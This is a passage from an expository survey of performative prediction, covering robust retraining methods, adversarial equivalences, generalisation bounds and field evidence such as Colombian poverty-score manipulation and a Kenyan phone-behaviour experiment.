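The coin from the previous section shows how robustness can backfire. Its performative risk is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², where ε measures how far the outcome follows the prediction. Suppose μ = 0.2 and the true ε is 0.15; these figures and the results calculated from them are illustrative, not published. One user believes that ε is 0.1 and plans for that value, while another guards against every ε from 0 to 0.15.

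| Model | θ | Risk at the true ε of 0.15 | Risk if ε were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum | 0.286 | 0.1929 | 0.2173 |
| Planned for ε = 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.1938 | 0.2125 |
| Guarded against 0 to 0.15 | 0.200 | 0.1980 | 0.2100 |

The wrong guess raises the risk by 0.0009, and the protection raises it by 0.0051, nearly six times as much. When outcomes follow predictions, a response lowers the risk of every model, so the worst case in the range is no response. The cautious user therefore chooses the same model as someone who ignores performativity. Plain retraining, which needs no estimate of ε, ends at θ = 0.235 with a risk of 0.1946, which is also lower than the guarded model's risk.

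The comparison changes if outcomes might move away from predictions. Suppose ε can range from −0.15 to 0.15. The worst case is then ε = −0.15, and the guarded model is θ = 0.154. If the true ε is −0.15, this model has a risk of 0.219, while the model planned for ε = 0.1 has a risk of 0.231.

### When the population acts as an adversary

Cyffers and colleagues prove that, for one kind of response, minimising performative risk is equivalent to training against an adversary. They describe the response as a push-forward, in which a rule that depends on θ moves each case from its starting point in a fixed base population. The user has to know the rule but not the shape of the base population.

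For classification, they assume that people with good outcomes (the lender's repayers) keep the same features, while people with bad outcomes (the defaulters) change theirs from x to x + Πθ, where the matrix Π determines how easily each feature moves. The shares of good and bad outcomes do not change. The model scores people by θ·x, and a higher score favours acceptance. If Π is symmetric and positive definite, this change raises every defaulter's score by θᵀΠθ, which makes defaulters harder to tell from repayers.

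Now consider an adversary that can move each defaulter by any Δ with

ΔᵀΠ⁻¹Δ ≤ θᵀΠθ.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no such Δ can raise the score by more than θᵀΠθ, and Δ = Πθ raises it by exactly that amount. The adversary would therefore choose the same shift that the defaulters make. The performative risk equals the average loss on repayers plus the worst-case loss on defaulters, each weighted by that group's share of the population.

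Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the adversary's radius here depends on the model. Suppose θ = (3, 4) and Π multiplies every coefficient by 0.02. Defaulters move 0.1 and their scores rise by 0.5, the same as under the adversary with a radius of 0.1 in an earlier section. If the lender doubles its coefficients, defaulters move 0.2 and their scores rise by 2, whereas an adversary with a fixed radius of 0.1 would raise them by only 1. The population therefore penalises large coefficients more heavily than a fixed adversary does. Cyffers and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the size of the best coefficients, and in this case the limit halves when the response doubles in strength.

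They also show that the performative risk is convex under these assumptions, however strong the response is. Earlier results required a weak response, but here only its direction matters. The coin's performative risk is likewise convex for any negative ε. But convexity helps only a user who looks for the optimum rather than retraining. Retraining on the coin diverges if ε is below −1, and in the pricing example it raises the price for ever, even though a single best price exists.

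The equivalence depends on defaulters moving in the direction that hurts the lender. If some entries of a diagonal Π are negative, the response makes the classes easier to separate along those features. The performative risk can then become non-convex, and modelling the response as adversarial would treat those changes as harmful to the lender when they actually help.

### Robust retraining

A user who can't model how the population responds can still retrain repeatedly, using DRO in each round. In *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) put an uncertainty set around the population that the last model produced. They then find the model with the lowest worst-case risk over that set, deploy it and repeat. A robust stable point is a model that this procedure returns unchanged.

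For some losses and sets, each round is the same as ordinary training with a penalty proportional to ‖θ‖², known as a ridge penalty. If the penalty curves upwards by at least κ, retraining shrinks the distance between any two models by a factor of at most

εβ/(γ + κ),

compared with εβ/γ for ordinary retraining. Robust retraining can therefore converge even when the loss itself is not strongly convex. The gap in robust risk between the stable point and the robust optimum is at most 2ε²L²/(γ + κ), with β, γ and L as in the previous section.

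However, for logistic regression the faster convergence has little to do with shifts in the data. An adversary that can only move inputs gives a penalty proportional to ‖θ‖, as explained earlier, and that penalty isn't strongly convex. Jia and colleagues get a penalty proportional to ‖θ‖² by also letting the adversary add a quadratic term in θ to the loss, which no change to a borrower's record could produce. In their simulation on the credit data, with 200 training cases and about 3,600 test cases, the robust version did clearly better than ordinary retraining when ε was large and about the same when it was small. Because the squared penalty is a ridge penalty, the simulation tests ridge regularisation as much as it tests DRO.

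A penalty can still help if the response is hostile. If the coin's user adds 0.15θ² to the loss in every round, retraining stops at μ/(1.15 − ε) instead of μ/(1 − ε).

| Response | Plain retraining | Retraining with the penalty | Performative optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes move away from predictions (ε = −0.15) | 0.174 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Outcomes follow predictions (ε = 0.15) | 0.235 | 0.200 | 0.286 |

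When outcomes move away from predictions, retraining misses the optimum without a penalty but reaches it with the right one. When outcomes follow predictions, the same penalty leaves retraining further from the optimum than it would be without one.

Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, let the adversary move the data and penalize the squared distance moved instead of fixing a radius, with a penalty weight that can depend on the model. In each round they find the worst version of every new case, then either retrain fully on those cases or take one gradient step. Both methods converge to a stable point if the loss is strongly convex and smooth, the population's response to the model is weak enough, and the penalty weight is high enough for each case to have a single worst version. If the search for worst versions is approximate,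 the model ends up near the stable point.

In this method, more robustness makes convergence harder to guarantee, the opposite of the result for a ridge penalty. Each round trains against worst cases found for the previous model, so the adversary's points shift between rounds even if no real person responds. With a constant penalty on moving points, a smaller penalty makes the adversary more powerful and the contraction factor larger. As this penalty grows, the convergence condition approaches the one for ordinary retraining.

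Wang and colleagues also ran the credit simulation, after perturbing the training data. They compared ordinary training with two robust methods, one based on earth mover's distance and the other on KL divergence. Once borrowers had responded, both robust methods were more accurate than ordinary training at every positive ε tried, up to 80, and less accurate only when ε was zero. The accuracy of the earth mover's method even rose with ε. Wang and colleagues suggest that the robust model pushes borrowers into positions that are easier to separate. This is doubtful, because every borrower in the simulation moves by the same amount in the same direction, so the distances between them don't change. Some of the advantage may come from the perturbed training data rather than from the response.

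### When a pilot group responds differently

Organisations often try a model on a small group first. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask how well such a model will do on the whole population when both respond to it. They don't assume any particular response, only that its size has a limit in Wasserstein distance. The gap between the two risks is then at most

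max of E_Q(ℓ) over Q near the population − min of E_Q(ℓ) over Q near the sample,

where "near" means within that limit. In the worst case, the sample makes the predictions come true and the population makes them fail. For instance, the pilot users of a navigation app might follow its advice while everyone else does the opposite. With the coin, a user who deploys θ = 0.25 would see a risk of 0.194 in a pilot group with ε = 0.15 and then 0.231 in a population with ε = −0.15.

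The size limit comes from the share of people in the sample whose data change after a deployment. This part of the bound shrinks to zero only if that share does, however much data is collected. An organisation that wants to change many people's outcomes therefore gets a weaker guarantee about what it has learned from them. Each round of retraining on the same group also loosens the bound, so the first model has the best guarantee. Rodemann and colleagues recommend using that model and treating later rounds as evidence of how many people respond. But the first model may not be the best one. With the coin at ε = 0.15, retraining lowers the risk from 0.198 to 0.195, and a worst-case bound cannot take this into account.

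Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the theory with German employment records. Job centres give training places to people who are likely to stay unemployed according to a model. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one changed feature 14 days later. With 95% confidence, a retrained model's loss on the original population would exceed its training loss by at most 0.30, of which 0.01 comes from sampling error and 0.29 from the response. Predicting a 50% chance for everyone gives a log loss of only 0.69, so the guarantee is weak even though few people's records changed. The calculation doesn't show how large the actual gap was, and they describe it as an illustration rather than an application because records of past predictions are rarely available.

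### When interests partly agree

An adversary is a good substitute for a population if people's responses raise the user's loss, leave outcomes unchanged, and stay within the adversary's budget. Spammers who rewrite their messages to pass a filter nearly meet these conditions. The adversary's moves must also resemble people's. At a cut-off of 60, applicants who can raise their scores by up to 10 points increase the lender's risk only to 0.3125, whereas an adversary that can move every score by 10 points increases it to 0.43. The adversary also pushes good borrowers below the cut-off, which no applicant would do.

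In the job centre example, the centre and the jobseeker clearly have shared interests. If the model predicts a long spell of unemployment, and the person gets a training place and soon finds work, the prediction was wrong but everyone is better off. A method that guards against high prediction loss treats this success as harm.

The lender and its applicants also share an interest in loans that the borrower can repay. Suppose again that applicants will put in up to 10 points of effort to be accepted, but the lender doesn't know whether raising a score changes anything else. Applicants may be purely gaming the score, or they may raise it by paying off old debts, after which 80% of them repay the new loan. The table gives the lender's average profit per applicant, counting 1 for each loan repaid and −1.5 for each default.

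| Cut-off | If applicants game the score | If applicants pay off debts |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1875 | 0.2500 |
| 70 | 0.2000 | 0.2375 |

A lender that guards against the worst case chooses 70, because gaming is the worse possibility at either cut-off. If applicants would have paid off their debts, this choice costs the lender 0.0125 per applicant, the same as a cut-off of 60 would cost it if they were gaming. The lender also turns away everyone who started between 50 and 60, all of whom would have become safer borrowers. Giving debt repayment a larger payoff in the table wouldn't change the choice, which depends only on the payoffs under gaming. The lender would choose 60 only if it could rule out pure gaming, which would require evidence of what happens to people who raise their scores.

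## How strongly do real populations respond to deployed models?

Most experiments on performative prediction simulate the population's response, as the credit study described earlier did. Field evidence is much scarcer, but it shows that people and institutions can respond strongly once they know a rule. The response depends heavily on which features the rule uses and who can change them. Few field studies give a value for the sensitivity ε, on which the convergence theorems depend.

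### A poverty score in Colombia

In 1994 Colombian municipalities began interviewing poorer households to score each family from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance, and later for other programmes. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) studied the records of about 18 million people in urban areas up to 2003.

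The government gave the scoring formula to municipal officials some time after July 1997. Until then, the number of people at each score changed smoothly around 47, but from 1998 it dropped sharply just above 47. Camacho and Conover estimate the size of this drop for each year's interviews, apparently as a percentage of people per point of score. (If scores were spread evenly, each point would hold 1% of people.) The estimates are below 0.1 in every year up to 1997, then 0.87 in 1998, 1.68 at the peak in 2001 and 1.55 in 2003. Measuring the response after one year would therefore have captured only about half of the eventual effect.

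Much of the evidence suggests that officials manipulated the scores, though families could also lie in their interviews. Camacho and Conover looked for families whose answers almost exactly matched those of another family in the same municipality and month. In the most suspicious places and months, they found about 415,000 people with such answers, and 97% of them scored below 47, compared with half of respondents in a 1993 national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same supervisor and data entry clerk.

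All municipalities received the formula at about the same time, so none can serve as a control group. Colombia also had a recession in 1999, but a recession would be unlikely to produce a sharp break at exactly the eligibility threshold of 47. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which did not affect anyone's benefits, also show no drop there. The drop was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in interviews from the six months before an election, and this result comes from just 132 observations.

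The total number of false scores is less certain. Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had false scores, a sixth of the urban records. This estimate assumes that the household surveys show what the true scores would have been.

This response differs from the best-response model, in which every point of change takes more effort, so people stop at the threshold. An official who copies a set of answers into thousands of files can choose a score of 31 as easily as 47, and the main deterrent is the risk of getting caught. For its second census, which started in 2003, the government wrote a new questionnaire and kept the formula secret. Camacho and Conover cite later work that found individuals manipulating that version too.

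### Paying people to change how they use their phones

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured how individuals respond. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded calls, texts and other activity. Lenders in Kenya use similar data to decide who gets a loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid participants according to how they used their phones.

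In some weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen participant a reward for one kind of action, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. For each US cent of reward per action, participants sent about 24.5 more texts a week, but they called only 0.5 more people during working hours. Incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing ones because they depend on somebody else. Participants also differed in how easily they could respond, with a person at the 90th percentile finding it 2.5 times as easy as a person at the 10th.

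Björkegren and colleagues use these responses to estimate the cost of changing each behaviour. If d extra actions cost a person αd²/2, a reward of b per action produces b/α extra actions. The estimated α is 0.035 for outgoing texts and 0.591 for outgoing calls, so the same reward produces about 17 times as many extra texts as extra calls. Their robust rule uses the coefficients that predict best after people have responded to those same coefficients. For predicting income, the standard rule subtracted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text, while the robust rule subtracted only 0.11 cents. The two rules gave similar weight to outgoing calls.

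In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them as, for example, a high earner. Only some of them saw the formula. The table gives the typical prediction error (root mean squared) across three targets (income, intelligence and overall phone activity).

| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| Reward, formula hidden | $4.00 | $3.80 |
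| Reward, formula shown | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Showing people the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23% and the robust rule's error by 13%. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that transparency worsens performance by at most 8%, based on comparing the robust rule when visible with the standard rule when hidden.

Participants who did not see the formula seemed to guess wrongly how high earners use their phones. High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts, but participants who knew only that they should act like a high earner made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts. Those who saw the formula made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. None of these four changes is statistically distinguishable from zero.

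The comparison between the two rules is also less certain than the estimates of individual responses. It uses 216 to 252 person-weeks for each rule when people could see it. For the income target, the average changes in behaviour were worth only about 13 cents under the standard rule, but that rule's error was 63 cents higher when people could see it. Most of that increase probably came from a few people who changed their behaviour a lot, or from chance differences between small groups. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income to begin with, so there was little accuracy to protect.

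The incentives lasted a week at a time, and the participants were volunteers. With more time, people might find easier ways to change their behaviour, though the researchers tried to allow for this by discussing methods with participants at the start. Few lenders could run such an experiment on their own customers. As a cheaper alternative, Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict the responses. Their predictions implied costs of changing behaviour that were too low, but that had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs.

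A questionnaire and a phone log are fairly rigid inputs. Neither study measures how applicants adapt free text to automated screening, where a language model could make each change very easy.

### How much can a platform change behaviour?

People also respond to a ranking or recommendation when they have no wish to game it. *Performative Power* (2022), by Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, proposes a measure of how far a firm can steer its users. Let z(u) be the data of user u now, and z_f(u) the data that u would produce if the firm took action f, such as updating its model. Performative power is

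max over f of the average over users of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where the maximum covers all actions open to the firm and dist is a distance that the analyst chooses.

Suppose the lender now accepts everybody, and applicants will put in up to 10 points of effort to get a loan. If it introduces a cut-off score of 60, a tenth of applicants raise their scores, by 5 points on average. Averaged over all applicants, the rise is 0.5 points. No other cut-off has a larger effect, so the lender's performative power over scores is 0.5 points.

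Competition can remove a firm's performative power. *Performative Power* shows that if two firms offer services that are perfect substitutes, both may have none, because users can switch to the other firm instead of adapting. A monopoly can have a lot, especially if it can make a different decision for each user. A firm with little performative power can't do better than ordinary training on the data it already has, because it can't steer people to produce data it would prefer.

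Measuring this power requires varying what users see. Suppose a search result loses 10 of every 100 clicks when it is moved down one place. The search engine's power over clicks is then at least 0.1, and may be higher, because the engine could take more drastic actions. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt ran an experiment on online search using a browser extension, which lets researchers change the page on a participant's own computer.

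### Predictions meant to change outcomes

Some systems are used to prevent the outcomes they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon return and provides extra care to keep them from needing to. It also describes the reverse case, in which doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts that the patient will die.

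From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a dropout risk score for each pupil in grades 6 to 9, calculated from over 40 features. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department said the predictions could lead to interventions that keep pupils in school. But it did not tell schools how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded how they responded.

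The effect of an individual prediction is hard to isolate. A score can change a pupil's chance of graduating only if somebody treats the pupil differently because of it. Teachers may already have known who was struggling, or may have lacked the money to help the pupils the system identified. Neither a change in the state's graduation rate nor a test of how accurately the scores predicted dropping out would show which of these had happened.

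*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental work by Faria and colleagues in which other early-warning systems reduced chronic absence and course failure. A school can influence these outcomes within a year, so the effect on graduation several years later could be smaller.

In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) define the quantities that an evaluation should estimate. The deployment effect is the average outcome with the system in use minus the average outcome without it. The retraining effect is the change in the average outcome when a retrained model replaces the current one. Performative bias is the change deployment causes in the average outcome of people with given features, and it carries over into any model trained on records collected after deployment.

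Boeken and colleagues show that identifying these quantities from one regime's data requires randomised deployment or further assumptions. One such assumption involves a "domain pivot", a set of variables that accounts for deployment's entire effect on the outcome. For the school, the pivot could be a pupil's features and whether the pupil got help.

Suppose, as before, that help raises the graduation rate of pupils with a certain record from 60% to 75%. Under the system, the school helps 80% of them, so 72% graduate. If old files show that the school used to help 20% of such pupils, then 63% would have graduated without the system, and the deployment effect is 9 percentage points. The school can calculate this without graduation data from before deployment.

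The calculation assumes that the system affects graduation only through the help pupils receive, and not, for example, by discouraging those it labels as likely to fail. It also assumes that the school's choice of whom to help didn't depend on unrecorded factors that also affect graduation. In Wisconsin, nobody kept the records that the calculation would have needed.

### Would the population have changed anyway?

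Random assignment is the most reliable way to distinguish a response to a new cut-off from the effect of a simultaneous recession. The lender could announce a cut-off of 60 in a randomly chosen half of its branches and lend to everyone in the other half. A recession would affect both halves, so if people scoring at least 60 defaulted at different rates in the two halves, the difference would come from the announcement.

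Such a test can require a lot of data. If everyone who scores between 55 and 60 moves up to 60, the default rate in this group rises from 20% to 22.5%. The lender would need about 4,200 borrowers on each side for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level. Checking the scores themselves would work better, because 5% of applicants would now score exactly 60, a spike that would be obvious among a few hundred people. Applicants may also hear about the rule from other branches, which would make the response look smaller than it is.

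A staggered rollout is often easier to arrange. The lender introduces the cut-off in some regions this year and in the rest next year, then compares how much the default rate changes in the two sets of regions. If the rate rises from 20% to 25% where the cut-off applies and from 20% to 23% elsewhere, the estimated effect is 2 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if the default rate would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both sets of regions. If the lender starts with the regions where it expects defaults to rise most, the estimate will include increases that would have happened without the cut-off.

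Boeken and colleagues cite a review that found hardly any post-deployment evaluations of the medical AI devices that the US regulator approved between 2015 and 2020. In medicine, random assignment can also be unethical or impractical.

### Testing for a response in a stream of cases

A standard drift detector raises an alarm when incoming data change, but it doesn't show whether the model caused the change. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose a detector that experiments on the stream of cases. It divides the range of one feature into bands and assigns predictions by band instead of using the model's. All cases in one band get the prediction 1, and all cases in the next get 0. The detector swaps the two predictions at a fixed interval, by default every 1,000 cases.

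If people respond to predictions, cases of a given kind should become more common (or rarer) while they receive one prediction, and the trend should change after the swap. The detector compares the first and last 100 cases of each period, then tests whether the changes differ between correctly and incorrectly predicted cases. An outside change should usually affect both groups alike, because its timing is unrelated to the swaps.

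Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the detector on artificial streams of 100,000 cases, with 50 runs for each setting. In the experiment below, predictions made similar cases rarer. The strength is the amount by which each such prediction lowers the weight of similar cases. This weight starts at about 0.5 on average.

| Strength of the response | Runs in which the detector raised an alarm |
|---|---|
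| None | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

Across all of Gower-Winter and colleagues' experiments, the false alarm rate was between 0% and 20%. They had set the statistical test to a level of 1%, so the rate was up to 20 times what they intended, although they call it low. If one stream in ten had a response of strength 0.001 and the rest had none, only about a third of alarms would be correct at the rates in the table.

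The detector also worked well on two real datasets, on water quality and loans, with simulated responses added. It missed every response in a third dataset, on credit card fraud, where only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent. A standard detector that tracks features found responses reliably when paired with a model that caused them, but could not distinguish them from other drift. Another standard detector, which tracks the model's errors, found nothing because the response didn't make the model less accurate.

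This test is very expensive for a lender, which has to refuse good applicants and accept bad ones on purpose. Using the real model for most cases would reduce the test's statistical power. The predictions must also stay in place long enough for people to notice and react. A large lender might receive 1,000 applications in a day, but applicants could take months to change their scores.

### What the estimates imply for ε

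The Kenyan experiment comes closest to measuring ε, the population's largest movement per unit change in the model, because the researchers varied the reward per action, which is also the coefficient in the decision rule. Under their cost model, changing the coefficient on outgoing texts by 1 cent moves the population by 1/0.035, or about 29 texts a week, and the same change for outgoing calls moves it by 1.7 calls a week. For a rule that uses both, ε is therefore about 29.

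This number means little without its units. If the lender counts both texts and calls in hundreds, the population moves by a hundredth as many units and each coefficient becomes a hundred times as large. ε then falls to about 0.003, even though people's behaviour hasn't changed. The convergence theorem compares ε with γ/β, which depends on both the shape of the loss and the units, so an estimate of ε is useful only alongside a particular model's loss function and data scale.

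A large ε also doesn't necessarily do much harm. If everyone sent 20 fewer texts, the lender could correct for it by changing the constant in its formula. The formula loses accuracy mainly because some people respond much more than others, and ε doesn't measure this difference.

The other estimates are harder to convert. In Colombia the threshold stayed at 47 throughout, and the population changed because officials learned the formula. If the three million false scores were wrong by 10 points on average, the population of 18 million moved by up to 1.7 points while the model's parameters did not change, which no finite ε can describe. A distribution map for this case would need officials' knowledge of the formula as a second input.

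Early-warning studies usually compare having a system with not having one, and there is no natural parameter distance between the two. They also report average outcomes, which can stay the same while the population changes substantially. The stream detector is designed to test whether a response exists, not to measure its size.

Performative power is more closely related to ε, but it measures how far individuals move. If two applicants swap scores, both have moved but the population is unchanged. The average individual movement is therefore an upper limit on how far the population moved. To relate this limit to ε, the analyst would also need to express the firm's action as a change in parameters, which is difficult for an action such as reordering search results.

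Even a perfect experiment with two models gives only a lower limit on ε, because ε is the maximum over all pairs of models. Suppose the lender tries cut-offs of 60 and 80 on applicants who respond perfectly. The two resulting populations are 1 point apart, so the measured sensitivity is 1/20 = 0.05 per point of cut-off. The map's actual sensitivity is 0.2, but the lender would measure a value near that only by comparing two cut-offs that are close together. The convergence theorem requires an upper limit, and no finite number of deployments can provide one without an assumption about how people would respond to untried models.
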